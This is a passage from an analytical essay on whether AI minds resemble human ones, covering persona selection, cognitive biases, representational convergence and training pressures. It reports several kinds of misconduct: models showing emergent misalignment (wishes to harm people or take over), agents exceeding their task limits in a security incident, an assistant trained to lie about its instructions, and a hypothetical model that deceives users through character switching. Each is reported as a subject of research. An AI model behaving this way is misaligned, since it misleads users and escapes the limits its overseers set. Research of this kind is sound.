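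The Yale Review draws a different conclusion from bizarre errors, arguing that whatever models of the world these systems have "are not like ours". This is convincing for failures that anyone can reproduce. A Go program with a human understanding of when stones are safe would not keep losing rings of stones, and it would not have needed three attempted repairs. The argument is weaker for occasional slips, since a person who says that Moses took two of each animal still has a human model of the story. An unfamiliar model is also not necessarily worse overall, since KataGo could still beat any professional who played ordinary Go against it.

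Strange failures undermine the common assumption that a system that can do a hard task can also be trusted with an easier one. Success can also mislead. The Yale Review describes a network from 2018 that was very accurate at telling malignant skin lesions from harmless ones in photographs. But it was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture, because doctors had often placed one beside the lesions that proved to be cancer.

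## What pulls AI systems towards human thinking, and what pulls them away

KataGo learned Go by playing against itself, so nothing in its training pulled it towards a human understanding of the game. Language models, by contrast, are first trained on an enormous amount of human writing. The best argument for expecting AI minds to be fairly familiar starts from what a system has to learn to predict that writing.

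### Characters learned from text

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes two stages of training. During *pretraining*, a language model learns to continue documents of all kinds. To continue a story in which a woman asks a secret rival for a job reference, it has to represent what each of them knows and wants. To continue a quarrel on a web forum, it has to track each writer's opinions and temper. The model therefore learns to simulate a huge range of characters, or *personas*, including real people, invented people and science-fiction robots.

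During *post-training*, developers give the model conversations between a user and a character called the Assistant, and adjust the model so that the Assistant's replies become more helpful, accurate and harmless. According to the persona selection model, this stage mostly selects and refines a character that the model could already simulate. On this view, someone using a chatbot is talking to something like a character in a story, and the language model is more like the story's author. Unlike the copied brain, such a system contains only what it could learn from human behaviour, and none of the machinery that produces that behaviour.

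On this account, each training example is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the examples so far make it 98 per cent likely that the Assistant is a conscientious programmer and 2 per cent likely that it is a malicious one. The conscientious programmer leaves a security hole in one program out of 100, and the malicious one in 50 out of 100. One example of insecure code raises the probability of the malicious programmer to about 50 per cent, and a second raises it to about 98 per cent. If the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps for a class on security, both programmers would have supplied it and the probabilities would not have changed.

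Real models have behaved in much this way. After researchers trained models to write insecure code, the models began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world, though nothing in the training examples expressed such a desire. When the researchers reworded the requests to ask openly for insecure code, the effect went away. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang et al. (2026) found a pattern of activity inside the affected models, the "toxic persona", that controlled the effect more strongly than any other. Marks and colleagues note that the same pattern appears when a model reads quotations from morally questionable characters. Training the affected models on a few hundred harmless examples reversed the effect.

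Some odd behaviour is also easier to explain if the Assistant is made from characters described in text. When someone asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, it wrote about "our ancestors" and "our biology". Another Claude model, running a vending machine business, told a customer that it was "wearing a navy blue blazer with a red tie". When researchers began Claude Opus 4's reply with words about hiding a secret goal, it completed the reply with the goal of making paperclips, a stock example from stories of AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training rewarded that goal.

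Work by other groups supports the claim that models learn characters before post-training. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, studied OLMo-3, a model whose developers published copies from many points in its training. They looked for *persona vectors*, directions in a model's internal activity that make its output more evil, flattering, rude or funny when added. The first usable ones appeared after 0.22 per cent of pretraining, although humour had barely emerged by the end. Vectors from early copies still worked on the finished assistant. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports a similar result for emotions. A simple detector could read them from models without post-training as accurately as from finished assistants.

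*Story Imprinting* (2026) trained assistants on short stories that contained only human characters. In one set of 6,000 stories, 100 showed a helpful person who began to give subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The trained assistant then gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of conversations with a user who turned rude, and never with a user who stayed polite. In another set, a character's body language suggested an unspoken dislike of spreadsheets, and the assistant became less likely to choose spreadsheet tasks. Assistants picked up more from characters who resembled them, and more from characters with ties to elite universities than from otherwise identical characters with ties to less prestigious ones.

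These results are strong evidence that an assistant's character is drawn from human material. They fit the persona selection model less well, because a story about a man called Alex is not obviously evidence about the Assistant.

The theory explains less about abilities. Language models have claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and Claude Haiku 4.5 once worked out that 3 + 5 = 8 was correct, answered that it was incorrect and then apologised. Marks and colleagues answer that the model is simulating a human-like Assistant but cannot do it well enough, just as an author who believes water boils at 50°C will write characters who believe it too. This is a reasonable explanation, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since almost any inhuman behaviour could count as a failed attempt at human behaviour. It also means the theory could be entirely right about an assistant's motives without explaining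 why its abilities are so uneven.

### Whether something else plays the character

A rival view holds that the Assistant is only a mask. Its proponents usually depict the underlying language model as a *shoggoth*, a tentacled monster from horror fiction, holding up a smiling human face. On this view, the model has goals of its own, which may be quite alien, and plays the Assistant for as long as that serves them. The view at the opposite extreme is that the language model is like an operating system that runs the simulation and has no goals, so anything that looks like purpose belongs to a simulated character.

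Marks and colleagues also describe an intermediate case, in which a model has a simple switch between characters. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about events only up to 2020. Its developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to simulate Alice most of the time and Bob whenever the Olympics come up. The model would then mislead its users even though neither character lied, and someone who studied only the characters would miss the deception.

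The evidence counts against both extremes but doesn't settle the matter. Outside conversations, post-trained models usually continue text much as they did before post-training, with no sign of a hidden agent pursuing its own plans. But in one test, researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message in which the user was about to flip a coin to choose between two tasks, one harmless and one about poisoning a city's water. The model wrote the result that led to the harmless task 88 per cent of the time and the other result 1 per cent of the time. Over many such messages, the version without post-training gave the two results about equal probability. The Assistant's preferences had affected the user's text, which would not happen if the model were a purely neutral simulator.

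Training can produce goal-directed behaviour without any human character behind it. Neural networks have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level, starting from random weights and using no human games. But Marks and colleagues think post-training is likely to repurpose a language model's existing ability to simulate characters, because deep learning probably has an inductive bias towards adapting what a network already has. Evolution did something similar when it turned the same bones into arms, wings and flippers. They acknowledge that this could change if post-training grew much larger or moved to tasks unlike anything in human text.

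### Human biases in language models

If language models learn human characters, they may learn human flaws too. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) gives two ways this can happen. The text that models learn from contains people's errors of judgement, and people who rate a model's answers during post-training may prefer answers that share their own biases. In *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026), Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji argue that models exaggerate human social biases and that newer generations exaggerate them more.

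For biases in reasoning, the results are mixed. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) examined eight of them in 45 models, using 2.8 million responses. The models behaved as a biased person would in 18 to 57 per cent of cases. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, used a measure that could also detect movement in the opposite direction. Seven models from 2025 made management decisions in 30 pairs of scenarios, five pairs for each of six biases. The two scenarios in a pair differed only in a detail that should not affect the decision, such as an irrelevant number. The score was

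s = k × (average answer with the detail − average answer without it) / (n − 1),

where n is the number of options on the answer scale and k is +1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means a shift in the human direction. On a scale with 11 options, a shift of one option towards the human bias scores 0.1.

| Bias | What sways people | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | A number they have just seen | +0.16 |
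| Availability | Examples that come easily to mind | −0.04 |
| Escalation of commitment | Money or effort already spent | −0.07 |
| Confirmation | A belief they already hold | −0.14 |
| Framing | Wording in terms of gains or losses | −0.34 |
| Loss aversion | Losses, more than equal gains | −0.59 |

Because there were just five scenarios, only the scores for anchoring and framing were statistically reliable. These two results fit poorly with the subtraction view. Someone without the framing bias would give the same answer whether a plan "saves 200 of 600 people" or "lets 400 of 600 die", and would score zero. The wording did affect the models, but in the opposite direction to people, and about twice as much as the irrelevant numbers did in the anchoring scenarios. Kraishan suggests that post-training may have pushed the models past neutrality. Earlier studies with other methods and models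 found effects in the human direction, and nobody has yet explained the disagreement.

In all four model families, the models that reasoned before answering were slightly more biased than comparable models that did not. The average difference was 0.03, which could be due to chance. No model became reliably less biased as it wrote more reasoning, though none wrote more than a few thousand words. Telling the models to repeat every number in the question before answering reduced anchoring in all five scenarios, but by less than a tenth.

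One might expect this if the bias has a different cause in machines. *CogBias* (2026) points out that evolution and limited resources shaped human biases, while those of language models come from statistical patterns in their training data. For a person with little time, starting from a nearby number and adjusting it may be a sensible shortcut. A model that learned the habit from text did not adopt it to save time, so it can keep the habit even when it has more time to think.

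### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Even systems that learn nothing from human text might come to resemble each other, because they all learn about the same world. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that increasingly capable neural networks converge on one statistical model of reality. They name the hypothesis after Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only shadows of real things. Under this hypothesis, pictures and sentences are like different shadows of the same objects, and a network that learned enough from either would arrive at the same model of those objects.

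Huh and colleagues give three reasons why AI networks might come to represent the world in similar ways. Few ways of representing the world are good enough for many tasks, so a network trained on more tasks has fewer to choose from. Larger networks are also more likely to be able to represent the best solution, if there is one, while two small networks may end up with different approximations to it. Finally, deep networks tend to find simple solutions that fit their data, and Huh and colleagues expect this tendency to get stronger as networks grow, which would leave large networks with fewer possible solutions.

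To compare two networks, Huh and colleagues looked at which items each network represents as similar. For every picture, they found the ten other pictures nearest to it inside a vision model. They then found the ten captions nearest to its caption inside a language model, and counted how many of those captions belonged to the ten nearest pictures. Language models that were better at predicting text matched vision models more closely. Among 78 vision models, those that could do more tasks had more similar representations, while weaker models varied more.

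Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that size alone can raise such scores. Networks with more units per layer look more alike by chance on many measures. Deeper networks have more layers to compare, and researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, which tends to be higher when there are more pairs. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and measuring how much agreement remained. Their corrected score is

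(real score − chance score) / (1 − chance score),

with a minimum of zero. The chance score is a level that about 95 per cent of the shuffled comparisons do not exceed. Suppose two small networks have a real score of 0.30 and a chance score of 0.15, while two large ones have 0.40 and 0.30. The large networks seem more alike, but their corrected score is 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the small ones.

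The correction greatly changed the results for measures that compare the whole pattern of similarities at once. On one of these, the correlation between a language model's ability and its agreement with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. When agreement was measured by the overlap between nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. More capable language models matched vision models more closely on which things are near each other, but not on how far apart things are. A street map and an underground map can likewise show the same stations next to each other but differ on most distances. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the *Aristotelian representation hypothesis*, after Plato's student.

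It is still unclear whether there is also agreement on the whole pattern. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction can itself remove a trend when it is applied to the best match among many layers. In one family of language models, it turned a rising trend of 0.68 into a falling one of −0.85, and they could predict the drop from properties of single models, without knowing whether any two models agreed. When they compared fixed layers, the corrected agreement still rose with the size of the language model.

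Another group found that the local agreement collapses when researchers use many more pictures but still count only ten neighbours. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of this to the test becoming finer. Among a thousand pictures, the nearest neighbours of a picture of a dog may include any other dog, while among a million they may all have to show the same breed in the same pose.

### Agreement with people

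Models can agree with each other without agreeing with people. Two networks could share a way of sorting pictures that people don't use, just as models from different companies often choose the same wrong answer. Huh and colleagues still expect networks to have some resemblance to brains, because both have to extract structure from images, sounds and words, and they cite studies that found such a resemblance.

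*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) predicts that if brains share the Platonic representation, larger models should match recordings of brain activity better than smaller ones, and so should models trained on more kinds of task or on both pictures and text. But for vision, at least, Linsley and colleagues found that the match with primate brains stopped improving as networks reached human accuracy. Such comparisons are also hard to interpret. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) warns that describing brain activity through a model's own features imposes the model's structure on the brain, so it looks instead for structure that brain recordings share.

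The Platonic picture also faces a philosophical objection. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that networks develop similar structures but argues that representations cannot converge on reality, because reality is not a representation. The objection does not affect the measurements, but it removes one reason to expect a single best way to represent the world, which a perfect mind and a perfect human would have to share.

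Today's networks may agree with each other, and to some extent with us, partly because they learned about the world through human choices. People decide what to photograph, build cameras that record the colours human eyes can see, and write captions about what interests them. If so, there is less reason to expect similar agreement from a system that learned from radar, genomes or factory sensors. Huh and colleagues concede a related point about the senses, that touch can reveal an object's shape but not its colour.

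### Pressures that people never faced

A network may learn from human material without having been under human pressures. Karpathy contrasts the pressures on animals with those on language models. An animal must keep its body alive in a dangerous world, and its survival may depend on allies and rivals. It faces many different tasks, and a serious failure at any of them can leave it without descendants, so evolution selects against glaring weaknesses. A language model's survival is not at stake in this way when it miscounts the letters in "strawberry".

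Commercial pressures shape language models after pretraining. Companies train the models to earn rewards on particular tasks, which Karpathy expects to produce an urge to guess what task will bring a reward. They also keep the versions that users like best in large-scale tests, which he expects to produce flattery. In an interview quoted in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (Willison, 2025), he calls the models "ghosts or spirits" rather than animals, since they come from imitating what people put on the internet. He also thinks it is possible and desirable to make them more like animals over time.

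Karpathy's contrast explains jaggedness well, but not every commercial pressure makes AI systems less like people. Flattery is a human habit, and a company that keeps whatever behaviour its customers like will tend to make its product seem more human. This pressure mostly affects how the system comes across, because a pleasant manner is compatible with almost any way of solving problems.

Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers affects methods more directly. It rewards a model for reaching the right answer, whether or not a person would have reached it that way. Suppose a model solves problems by a textbook method 90 per cent of the time and by a strange shorthand 10 per cent of the time, and the shorthand succeeds twice as often. Training by imitation would keep those proportions. If each round of reward training multiplies each method's share by its success rate, then rescales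 the shares, the shorthand accounts for 64 per cent of attempts after four rounds and 78 per cent after five. The textbook method would persist only if it succeeded as often or if something else rewarded it. This example is extremely simplified, but it shows how a learner can start with human methods and abandon them without anyone intending it.

Such training also favours some abilities over others. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* that current methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than hard-to-measure ones. He adds that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research but prioritises other work, including automating AI research. A model's strengths and weaknesses therefore depend partly on what its developers consider urgent.

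### Uneven training effort

Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, turn the idea of uneven pressure into a mathematical theory. Training changes a network in many small steps, each in the direction that most reduces its errors on the training task. A step may improve one ability a lot and another hardly at all. The share of a step's effect that goes to ability i is

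Eᵢ = |∇Cᵢ · g| / Σⱼ |∇Cⱼ · g|,

where g is the gradient, which sets the direction of the step, and ∇Cᵢ is the direction that would improve ability i fastest. Jaggedness in this theory is the variance of the gains. Gains of 6, 3 and 3 points have a variance of 2, while three gains of 4 points have a variance of zero.

The theory implies that an ability improves slowly if the training task hardly depends on it, even when the network could have learned it. With a fixed budget, more effort on one ability leaves less for the others, unless they share some structure. For example, practice at algebra may also help with physics. Such shared structure is one possible source of the general factor in benchmark scores.

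Shu and Wei report no experiments, but they make testable predictions. Concentrating effort early in training should make abilities uneven later. Making a model larger while keeping a narrow training goal should improve the model broadly but leave some unevenness. Adding a separate goal for a neglected ability, such as long-term planning, should restore it.

The proof of their central theorem doesn't support its conclusion that uneven effort guarantees uneven gains, apart from small errors. It establishes only a minimum gain for each ability. If a unit of effort achieves twice as much early in training as later, one early unit spent on algebra and two later units spent on planning would produce equal gains. The conclusion does follow if effort is equally productive throughout training.

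The theory also describes only how unevenly a system's own abilities improve. It doesn't compare them with people's abilities, which are uneven too. Training would produce a human mix of strengths and weaknesses only if it emphasized abilities in the same proportions as evolution and upbringing do, and no company has a reason to aim for that.

### Distinctions without human concepts

More radically, a machine's thoughts may not translate into human ones. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) propose that language models may use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept, which they call *xeno-representations*. In set notation, these are M \ H, where M is the set of distinctions a model uses and H is the subset that people can interpret.

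They support it with a counting argument. Every description is a finite string of symbols, so there are no more descriptions than whole numbers. If a network has infinitely many possible internal states, there are more ways to divide those states into two groups than there are whole numbers, so some of the divisions have no description.

Real networks have a finite number of states, but a similar point holds. Ten units that can each be on or off have 1,024 possible states, and there are about 10³⁰⁸ ways to divide those states into two groups. There are fewer than 10¹⁴⁴ strings of up to 100 letters and spaces, so almost none of the divisions can have a description that short.

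The argument is valid, but it applies equally to ten light switches, and no one thinks light switches have alien concepts. Almost all of the divisions are arbitrary, and neither the switches nor a network uses them. Pierucci and colleagues accept this. They count a distinction as a representation only if it consistently tracks something and affects what the model does, and they treat whether trained models have xeno-representations as an open empirical question.

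To identify a concept in an AI system that can't be put into human terms, researchers would have to find the same internal structure in many situations, show that changing it has consistent effects, and find that every attempt to describe it in human terms remains poor or unstable. The lack of a word for it would not be enough. Russian has separate basic words for lighter and darker blue, but English speakers can learn the difference in a minute. The faint patterns that image networks use to recognise a cat may be the nearest known case, though people can at least say what the patterns are signs of.

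Researchers mostly find familiar concepts inside language models, but this is weaker evidence that models think like humans than it seems, because researchers mostly look for familiar concepts. In one common method, they take examples that a person has labelled, perhaps as honest or dishonest, and look for a difference in the model's internal activity. This method could not reveal a distinction that nobody had thought of. Marks and colleagues see a similar problem with their own evidence, since whatever a model learns from scratch in post-training may be harder to interpret than what it learned from human text.

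Xeno-representations may be more likely in systems that sense the world differently from people. An electronic nose identifies chemicals by the combined response of several gas sensors over time, and a network trained on its signals might use categories that don't match any smell people perceive. Xeno-representations seem less likely in language models, because so much of what these models learn is about human categories. Agreement between language models would not rule out xeno-representations, because two models could converge on the same distinction and people might still be unable to interpret it.

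### Whether values carry over

Human text is full of moral judgements that models can learn to reproduce. But a person who has learned a principle also applies it to new situations in ways others can usually anticipate. Pachocki argues that nobody can assume this of machine intelligence, because it comes from a fundamentally different process. He distinguishes *goal alignment* (trying to do an assigned task) from *value alignment* (holding to general principles when instructions are unclear or a situation is unfamiliar).

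His example is a security incident in which AI agents exceeded the limits of their task. They followed a rule against manipulating people, but took other actions that violated the spirit of the values they had learned elsewhere. Someone who refuses to trick a guard into opening a door would usually also refuse to pick the lock, since both are ways of getting in without permission. The agents seem to have learned the rule without the reason behind it. One incident can't establish how general this pattern is, and people are not always consistent either.

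Supporters of the persona selection model reply that if an assistant is a human-like character, people can use what they know about human character to predict it. For example, a developer that wants an assistant to keep its instructions secret could train it to say that it has none, or that it can't discuss them. Both answers protect the secret, but Marks and colleagues expect the first to produce a character that is more willing to lie about other things. They also expect dangerous behaviour to come from recognisable traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment, which researchers know how to look for. The essay *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* agrees that less human motives would make it harder to ensure that an AI system behaves safely in new situations, because people would understand those motives less well.

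An AI system that learns from human text can be predictable without being good, since that text includes many villains. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) also warns that an assistant assembled from fragments of many speakers may be a patchwork, with values that nobody intended. The stories about spreadsheets show how easily an assistant can pick up a preference that nobody stated.

Pachocki doubts that a well-chosen character would survive heavy optimisation. He thinks that if developers train an AI with generally good intentions for long enough on very hard objectives, it can learn to adapt its good-sounding thoughts to justify whatever achieves the objective. Marks and colleagues also consider it plausible that their model will become less useful as post-training grows, although they saw no sign of this during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

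The available measurements are on a much smaller scale. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that in OLMo-3, training on human-style preferences was mainly what suppressed evil and flattering behaviour, and that later reinforcement learning on checkable tasks changed little. The model was small and had far less reinforcement learning than a leading company would use, so the result does not rule out Pachocki's concern. Repeating the measurement at intervals during a leading model's training would be a more direct test.

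The failure Pachocki describes is also familiar in humans. People under pressure to meet a target often find reasons why a rule does not apply to them this time. Heavy optimisation could therefore make an AI system less trustworthy without making it less human.
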